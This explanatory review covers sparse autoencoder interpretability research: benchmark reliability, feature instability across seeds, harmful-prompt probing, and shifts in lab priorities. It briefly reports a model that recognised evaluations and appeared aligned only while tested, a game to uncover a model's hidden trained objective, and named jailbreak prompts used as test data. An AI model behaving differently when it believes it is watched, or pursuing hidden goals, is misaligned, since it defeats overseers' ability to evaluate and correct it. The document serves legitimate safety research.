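Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first measured repeatability by scoring one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any variation in its scores was noise. The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must be for someone to be reasonably confident that one is better.

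| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

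On TPP, the smallest reliable gap is almost as large as the score itself.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and checked whether artificial versions of the metrics ranked them in the same order as MCC. For features the SAEs had room to learn, sparse probing had rank correlations with MCC of 0.48 to 0.87. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its standard setting of 10 latents. SCR's was 0.65 at the same setting but −0.64 when it removed 500 latents, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not test them this way.

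The remaining test was whether metrics can distinguish between SAEs as they train. One group contained four very different SAEs, scored at 28 points during training. When TPP removed 50 or more latents, its scores fell over training for all four, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR scores fell for two of the four at the metric's standard setting.

Another group contained four slight variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three seeds. This is closer to what researchers usually compare. Only seven of Chanin's 34 measures, counting each setting separately, could distinguish differences between the variants from chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were two settings of sae-probes and RAVEL's combined score. On many of the rest, including the standard settings of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best with each seed. A paper that uses one run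 per variant could therefore report an improvement that another seed would reverse.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The most reliable metric was sae-probes, but it has serious limits. It separates variants of the same design poorly, and probing may reach its ceiling too early. In the synthetic tests, accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

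Chanin also damaged a real SAE to test which metrics would detect the damage. One version had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, and another had random weights but the same average number of active latents.

| SAE | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

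Shuffling an SAE's decoder did not change its sae-probes score, because the probe uses only the latents' values, not their directions. The shuffled SAE could no longer reconstruct activations or steer the model sensibly. Anyone who wants to use latents for steering therefore also needs RAVEL or a similar test.

The audit weakens SAEBench's case for Matryoshka without overturning it. Two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka led were SCR and TPP. The other three, absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, still support it, as do the synthetic results. The audit is also limited, because its training comparisons used only Gemma 2 2B and its main test against ground truth used one kind of synthetic data. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variations of that data.

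### Same model, same data, different seed

None of SAEBench's metrics measures whether a second training run would produce the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which first appeared in 2025, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights.

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs latents one to one across dictionaries and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

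Two SAEs trained with different random seeds on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. For Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Someone who searched a single SAE for that concept could miss it because of the seed used in training.

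Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. They learnt from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities between its dictionaries may partly reflect the shared seed.

Overlap depends heavily on the SAEs' design and training budget, as well as on the model. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 92% of latents with a dictionary of 512, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, although the largest dictionary also had twice as many active latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.9 and found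 20% overlap after training on 200 million activations, but almost none between SAEs trained repeatedly on a sample of 12,288.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reporting agreement of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's result than it seems to, because the 0.80 is the average similarity of matched latents, whereas Paulo and Belrose measure the share above a threshold. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

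Low agreement between runs also doesn't show that a dictionary is false. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs with 160 latents were used to recover 80 features. The SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched one another with only 0.77, because each feature had several good candidates and different runs ended up with different ones.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

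Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, but the best match among thousands of random directions can be fairly close. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated this chance level and compared it with the agreement between SAEs trained from different random seeds on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when agreement between seeds was still no better than chance. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30.

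On Pythia-410M, with enough training, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. Liu also found that restarting dead latents raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level without restarts. A researcher who measured agreement only at epoch 10 would have reported excellent repeatability. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly found that, with little compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder similarity is within 1.5% of chance.

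The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between two SAEs is too high to be due to chance. The activations they used have 4,096 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. Even the closest match among 131,000 random directions would be far below the 0.7 threshold. Some structure in the model or the data must be leading the two SAEs to learn some of the same latents.

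Matching SAEs one latent at a time may also be too strict. Two SAEs can span the same plane with differently rotated pairs of latents, so the pairs match even though no single latent does. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* makes this distinction in its title. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether removing matched latents has the same effect on the model's output. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of matched latents passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

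### Rewording the input

A latent can also be unstable within a single SAE. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase.

One study trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of K, the number of latents the SAE keeps for each input, using three seeds per combination. Common latents were stable. For rare ones, the probability of staying active fell from 0.645 at K = 32 to 0.591 at K = 64 and 0.497 at K = 128. Dictionary size made hardly any difference. Reconstruction, the usual score, improved as K rose, even though rare latents became less stable.

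They attribute the instability to the cutoff. A latent that barely makes the top K can drop out when a paraphrase slightly changes the scores. Latents nearest the cutoff dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss to keep active latents ranked above their closest rivals on paraphrases. This raised the stability of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points with little change in reconstruction.

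Some of these dropouts are correct, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when the word disappears. The study also counts a latent as rare if it is active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs. With K = 32 and 12,288 latents, the average latent is active on at most 0.26% of inputs, so much of the dictionary falls below the range the study tested.

### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

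Heap and colleagues applied SAEs to models with random weights and found that label scores hardly changed. Korznikov and colleagues left the model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. If the usual metrics show that an SAE has learnt true features, an SAE that is prevented from learning them should score much worse.

They trained three restricted versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One had a decoder fixed at random directions, so only the encoder could learn. Another had a fixed random encoder. The third, called soft-frozen, could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

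The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, and explained 79% of the variance against 85%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics do not establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. For sparse probing, they suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

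However, calling the soft-frozen version "random" overstates how restricted it is, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an entirely different direction learnt in training. The stricter versions did worse on some tests. With the decoder fully fixed, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, although it matched the ordinary SAE on sparse probing in one setting. Chanin's SAE with random weights throughout did much worse than the original on RAVEL. The metrics can therefore be used to detect an SAE that has learnt nothing, but they are poor at showing how much an SAE has learnt beyond that.

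Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and they offer the restricted versions as a minimum standard for new designs to beat. Beating them would be evidence that a design finds features the model really has. Judging whether it is useful requires comparing it with other methods for the same task, and Karvonen and colleagues had already found that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks.

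## Why Google DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders in 2025

In 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind mainly aimed to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on larger models and to do basic research on SAEs. In March 2025, seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, the team announced that it was deprioritising the basic research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that SAEs could not beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. Other researchers had reported similarly disappointing results on other tasks.

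Smith and colleagues already thought that SAEs were far from capturing a model's definitive set of concepts, and doubted that one existed. But an imperfect tool could still help people debug a model or detect whether it was only pretending to be aligned. The team reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with such ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The team therefore looked for a downstream task, one that people can define and score without mentioning interpretability, on which SAEs seemed likely to do better than other methods.

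### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Google DeepMind's researchers chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocuous, such as its word count. A classifier that relied only on dangerous words would misclassify these.

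The team also tested whether a classifier had learnt to recognise harmful intent or only quirks of its training data. They used out-of-distribution prompts, which came from other sources and included jailbreaks and rewordings absent from that data.

| | Training and validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, and internal chat data |
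| Jailbreaks | Three persona or role-play prompts and an adversarial suffix | Two other prompts, known as "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Harmless rewordings | Count the words in the request, or ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat the request in capitals, or find synonyms for its key words |

All the classifiers used activations from layer 20. The dense linear probe used all 3,584 numbers in the residual stream there. A k-sparse probe used only k latents from an SAE:

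score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + v_k f_k + b

where f₁ to f_k are the latents' values, and training sets the weights v and the constant b.

The team chose latents by comparing each one's average value on harmful and harmless training prompts and keeping the k with the largest differences. For example, a weapons latent might average 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.2 on harmless ones, while a cooking latent averages 0.1 and 0.4. The differences are 1.3 and 0.3, so a single-latent probe would use the weapons latent. Selecting latents with a method based on an L1 penalty gave similar results.

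Smith and colleagues expected the dense probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, because it is trained on labels and an SAE is not. They thought the sparse probes might do better out of distribution. A dense probe can combine thousands of small clues, including coincidences in the training data. The researchers assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to rely on those concepts, which should also appear in unfamiliar prompts.

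The dense probe turned out to be almost perfect everywhere. Its AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 out of distribution, which means that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. (The summary of an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded with Neel Nanda in July 2025 gives this as 99.9% accuracy, which is a different measure.)

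Probes using a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the sparse probes fitted the training set and did nearly perfectly on the validation prompts. But they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to have an advantage.

### Why the prediction failed

Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost information. The team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of latents. This lowered the AUROC by less than 0.003 on prompts similar to the training data, but by 0.048 out of distribution with the original Gemma Scope SAEs. A fall of that size from 0.999 means the probe ranks about one positive-negative pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. Choosing better latents could not have recovered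 the lost information, because it was in the reconstruction error.

The team also suspected that Gemma Scope's SAEs were the wrong ones for the task. Those for the chat model had learnt from its activations on web text formatted as user prompts rather than on real conversations, so they might have missed concepts specific to chat. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Resetting some latents to make room for new concepts made no significant difference, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data. The team found this curious and thought their measurements might be too noisy to detect small improvements.

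They left four explanations open:

- *Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts.* A sparse probe would then fail even with a perfect SAE. The label may also depend on the values of whoever wrote the rules for it, but that makes it surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.
- *The latents may be too messy.* The model may use simple concepts that the SAE captures only roughly.
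- *Some directions may be missing from the dictionary.* The probe would have to approximate them with the latents it has.
- *Accidental patterns may have good latents too.* If a latent for violence and a latent for a formatting quirk separate the training prompts equally well, a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the one for violence.

Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true. Better training could fix messy or missing latents but could not make a complicated concept simple. Removing the latents for accidental patterns might also help, but the team had already done something similar by cleaning the data.

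That cleaning was the one success for SAEs in the project. In an early version of the dataset, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. This also helped the dense probe, which beat the SAEs with a near-perfect score, since it might otherwise have learnt to treat questions as harmless.

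### The same comparison on 113 datasets

A result on one task could be due to chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets, which later became the basis of the sae-probes metric. The tasks included recognising names of basketball players, happy tweets and front-page headlines. The team ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

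If researchers try enough SAEs, one will beat the baseline on some test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a test they called the quiver of arrows. For each dataset, a researcher picks whichever of five standard methods does best on validation data and measures its AUROC on separate test data. The researcher then repeats the process with SAE probes added to the options. If the probes are a useful addition to the quiver, the average test AUROC should rise.

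SAE probes did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. The team then tried conditions where they expected a basis of interpretable concepts to help more. They trained on as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half the labels. None of these conditions gave SAE probes a meaningful advantage on average.

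They also changed the test data in eight tasks, for example by translating it, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. In a task to recognise the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Lieberum and colleagues had trained Gemma Scope on mostly English text, so this may be a flaw in that release that its users inherited. Among eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, the later ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

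In October 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported the main result in favour of SAE probes, a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so their probe could use evidence from every token. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments. To see whether this explained the difference, they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, and SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%.

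But this compared a classifier that could use the whole prompt with one that saw only the end. Bricken and colleagues had given their baseline the same treatment, taking the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations. That works poorly, because single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, which learns how much weight to give each token:

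score = α₁(x₁ · v) + α₂(x₂ · v) + … + α_T(x_T · v)

Here x₁ to x_T are the activations at the prompt's T tokens, and the vector v determines what the probe detects. Another learnt vector, q, sets the weights α. Tokens with a larger x_t · q get more weight, and the weights add up to 1. With this baseline included, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of the datasets. The Anthropic dataset may have been one of the few on which SAE probes do better, but it was not public, so the team could not check.

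A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers worked hard on a baseline, and then the improvement disappeared.

SAEs have improved since then, but it is unclear by how much. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) write that newer designs, including their own, have answered the objections about probing. Their SAE outperformed both older designs and raw activations on SAEBench, but they describe its gains as marginal on the 113-dataset benchmark on which those objections were based.

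### Unlearning and steering

Probing only reads a model's activations. If latents correspond to things the model uses, changing them should also be a good way to control the model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. To measure that knowledge, they started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions. They excluded lucky guesses by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B.

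The team selected latents that were often active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia. Setting these latents to zero was ineffective, but setting them to a negative number whenever they became active worked. For one question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability when a latent for natural selection was set to zero. When the latent was set to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with equally high probability.

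Farrell and colleagues compared this method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights. On Gemma 2 2B, both could remove a similar amount of knowledge. The SAE method harmed answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, more than RMU did, but harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less. It also left the knowledge in the weights, where someone with the model could recover it. RMU had a flaw too, since it made Gemma 2B choose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. SAEs came closer to matching the alternative here than in the probing comparisons, but the team still concluded that SAE-based unlearning would need a large improvement to succeed.

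The gap was wider on steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether each method could detect a concept in text and make the model write about it, using 500 concepts for each of four layers across the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on including the concept, on following the user's instruction and on fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores 0.

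The table shows the averages for the main methods.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
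| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked best by a wide margin. Most methods that changed activations did badly, and the linear probe, although very good at detection, did worse than SAEs.

The two rows for SAEs suggest that automatic labels caused much of their trouble with detection. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's automatic labels, and choosing a latent using labelled examples rather than its automatic label raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor results are partly due to shallow labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

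Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this weakness in *Steering LLMs?* and found that SAEs could come close to LoRA on AxBench when they used a supervised method to select and label latents. This is a large improvement on the original result, though LoRA itself scored well below prompting. Using supervision also gives up some of the SAEs' main advantage, which is that they need no labelled data.

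These studies are less independent than they look. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the paper on 113 datasets, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the post and the unlearning paper. Most of the experiments also relied on Gemma Scope. But the Llama results make it unlikely that flaws in Gemma Scope explain all the findings, and AxBench came from a separate group at Stanford. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

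### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" but would keep SAEs as one of their tools. They did not think SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them. They would consider returning to fundamental SAE research if they found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the core problems. In the meantime, they planned to compare models before and after training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and try to interpret reasoning models.

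The team would not have made this decision on the basis of its own experiment alone. They called the results disheartening but gave more weight to how hard it was to find successes anywhere. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so difficult to find convincing tasks on which SAEs beat simple baselines. The clearest success they knew of was in stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in code. Regular expressions are a simple concept that is probably easy to capture with an SAE.

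The DeepMind team thought that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so. It also speculated that researchers had put too much effort into them. It thought future work should focus less on reconstructing activations more accurately with the same number of latents and more on fixing known faults such as absorption, and it mentioned Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

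The decision was a reasonable one about how one team should spend its time, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs in general. The harmful-intent experiment covered one concept in one model, and the team published it as an informal research note. Smith and colleagues said it was hard to know how much to conclude from any single success or failure. They were looking for problems that suited their technique, so a failure could mean that the technique was poor or that they had picked the wrong problem.

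### Did the experiment test SAEs at all?

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the DeepMind team had picked the wrong problem. Marks made the argument on X and later copied the exchange under the team's post: even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than how good the SAE was.

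According to Marks, a fairer test would use what people understand about the latents. Someone could read the labels and remove latents that look irrelevant before training the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something like this on three of their shifted tasks, using OpenAI's o1 model to judge relevance. Keeping only the most relevant of eight latents raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, the probe did better with all eight. Both gains were much smaller than the losses the change in data had caused.

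Marks also thought that losing to simple methods should count against interpretability more broadly. A linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so Marks treated it as a baseline from outside interpretability. If the probe does better, the task did not require interpretability.

Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one of the reasons the team had changed its mind. Several attempts to use SAEs for useful tasks had failed, and the few successes seemed contrived or were about discovery. Researchers had also found a growing list of faults in SAEs, including absorption, missing concepts and latents that did not respond to everything they should. Nanda defended the choice of task, arguing that if the case for SAEs is that they are practical, they should help with things people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He said it would have been good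 enough for SAEs to come close to the linear probe, but the large gap suggested that they had not found the right concepts.

Marks is right that the experiment can't show how well an SAE decomposes activations, and the team makes much the same point in its own list of explanations. But Nanda's argument doesn't depend on showing this, because someone deciding whether to use SAEs to monitor prompts wants to know whether they work better than a probe, whatever the reason.

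A commenter on the post suggested that researchers might separate the two questions by testing which method better predicts something the model does, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The model may represent a concept that overlaps heavily with harmful intent but doesn't match the benchmark's definition. A linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels will learn the benchmark's concept, while an SAE may find the model's own.

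Marks and the DeepMind team also disagreed about what interpretability is for. Marks estimated that only about 35% of its expected value comes from finding problems nobody had anticipated. Most of the rest comes from cases where people know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might be giving the answer it represents as true or the answer it predicts a person would believe. If the two match on every question people can check, no labelled dataset distinguishes them, so nobody can train a probe to tell them apart. Someone who understood the latents might still be able to tell which one the model was giving.

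Marks and colleagues had tried this on a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. They removed latents that seemed to be about gender, without using any data labelled by gender. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the experiment less impressive but still thought the approach could work on harder cases. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

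### The critique in AI Frontiers

Two months after the announcement, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) used it as evidence against the whole field. The article places SAEs at the end of a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. One earlier method was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. A 2018 study found that some of these maps hardly changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. The article also cites a 2023 circuit analysis of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The analysis took months, and it explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly.

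The article mainly argues that a leading model is too complex to compress into an explanation short enough for people to hold in mind. Its weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what it does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The article recommends working from the top down, with methods such as representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons without first splitting them into small parts.

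The argument about compression is a good reason to doubt that anyone will fully explain a large model, but it is a weaker objection to partial explanations, which were all the DeepMind team still hoped for. The evidence for the top-down alternative is mixed. A linear probe reads a pattern across the whole residual stream, so its success at detecting harmful intent fits the top-down approach. But linear artificial tomography, a method from the original work on representation engineering, scored 0.127 on steering in AxBench, below the 0.165 for SAEs. The article's author also helped develop representation engineering, and so has a stake in the comparison.

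### SAEs as tools for discovery

In *Position*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept most of the negative results but think those results cover only one kind of task. In probing, unlearning and steering, the researcher starts with a concept, such as harmful intent, and wants to do something with it. SAEs have done better when the researcher starts with a question and looks for concepts that answer it.

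One of Peng and colleagues' examples of discovery is finding out what makes people click on a headline. An SAE can turn each headline into a list of active latents. Software then picks out the latents that predict clicks, and a language model labels them. One label might be "surprise", a familiar concept the researcher had not thought to test. A linear probe trained on the same clicks could predict them, perhaps more accurately, but it would not list the reasons. Peng and colleagues also count the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku as discovery, because Lindsey and colleagues did not know in advance which concepts the model would use to write a rhyme.

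They also explain why SAEs start at a disadvantage when the concept is known. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. With enough labelled data, a classifier trained on the full activation should do at least as well as one trained on the latents. SAEs could still do better when labels are scarce, but Kantamneni and colleagues had looked for that advantage and not found it.

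Discovery can also produce false positives. If a dictionary has 16,000 latents and none of them is related to clicks, testing each one with a 5% false-positive rate will still pick out about 800. Researchers therefore have to check any discovery on new data.

SAEs also need to be compared with other methods of discovery, and the results partly repeat those from probing. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Its activations often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of those labels looked wrong on inspection. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the labels 25% of the time. But the researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences.

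Similarly, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent for punctuation separated the two surprisingly well because the AI text more often ended in a full stop. Running a linear probe over other text and looking at where it was most active led to the same conclusion. The latents were still more convenient because their labels and examples were already on Neuronpedia. They can also separate several patterns in a dataset, whereas a linear probe combines them into one score.

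The most realistic test of discovery was an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in March 2025. Teams had to identify the hidden objective a model had been trained to pursue. Wiblin's summary of the interview with Nanda lists the game among the field's main successes because teams that used SAEs won. Yet Marks reported that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was also a good baseline. Semantic search needs the training data but not the model's activations. Marks concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realised.

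In the exchange with Marks, Nanda agreed that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery, and leaned towards making discovery the field's central focus but saw good arguments on both sides. By July, Nanda was describing SAEs to Wiblin as useful but overhyped.

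## Methods adopted since 2025 and whether the shared tools carried over

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had already dropped basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), moved away from the goal SAEs were meant to serve, the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. A year later Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. By then researchers had built dictionaries, a training library, benchmarks and much of a public website around SAEs, and all of this could have become obsolete along with SAEs.

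### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) called the new approach pragmatic interpretability. The team would pick problems that matter for the safety of future AI systems and that suit people who know how to study a model's internals. It would measure progress on proxy tasks, each of which has an objective score and stands in for a larger goal that nobody can measure yet. To judge a proxy task, researchers ask whether success on it would convince them that they had come closer to that goal.

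By this standard, the team had spent much of 2024 on the wrong measure. It had worked on making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how low the error needed to be or what a slightly lower error would make possible. The team thought it had learnt far more from testing SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team took the model's activations and subtracted a direction that represented being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting a direction can disturb a model in other ways, so 8% is not a precise estimate of how often it would misbehave in ordinary use, but the result gave good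 reason to distrust the 0%.

This kind of steering needs no dictionary of latents. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that it had worked better here than more complex methods. The team therefore recommends trying simple methods first and using a complicated one only if they fail.

The useful results the DeepMind researchers knew of came from a very incomplete understanding of models, and a nearly complete one still seemed far out of reach. But they couldn't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment, and they did not want everyone to stop working on it. They accepted that their own new work was broader than mechanistic interpretability.

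One critic replied under the post that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from small improvements, which could reduce the risks from AI substantially even if nobody solves the whole problem. The historical argument is weak because we can't judge how often curiosity leads to useful results from famous successes alone. The worry about proxy tasks is harder to dismiss, because researchers working on a predefined task get no credit for finding a problem nobody expected.

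### Anthropic's update of December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team changed over the previous year. The team's main aim had been to decompose models fully into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It turned to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models represent at more abstract levels.

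One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models work out more of their answers internally, monitors that read only text will miss more.

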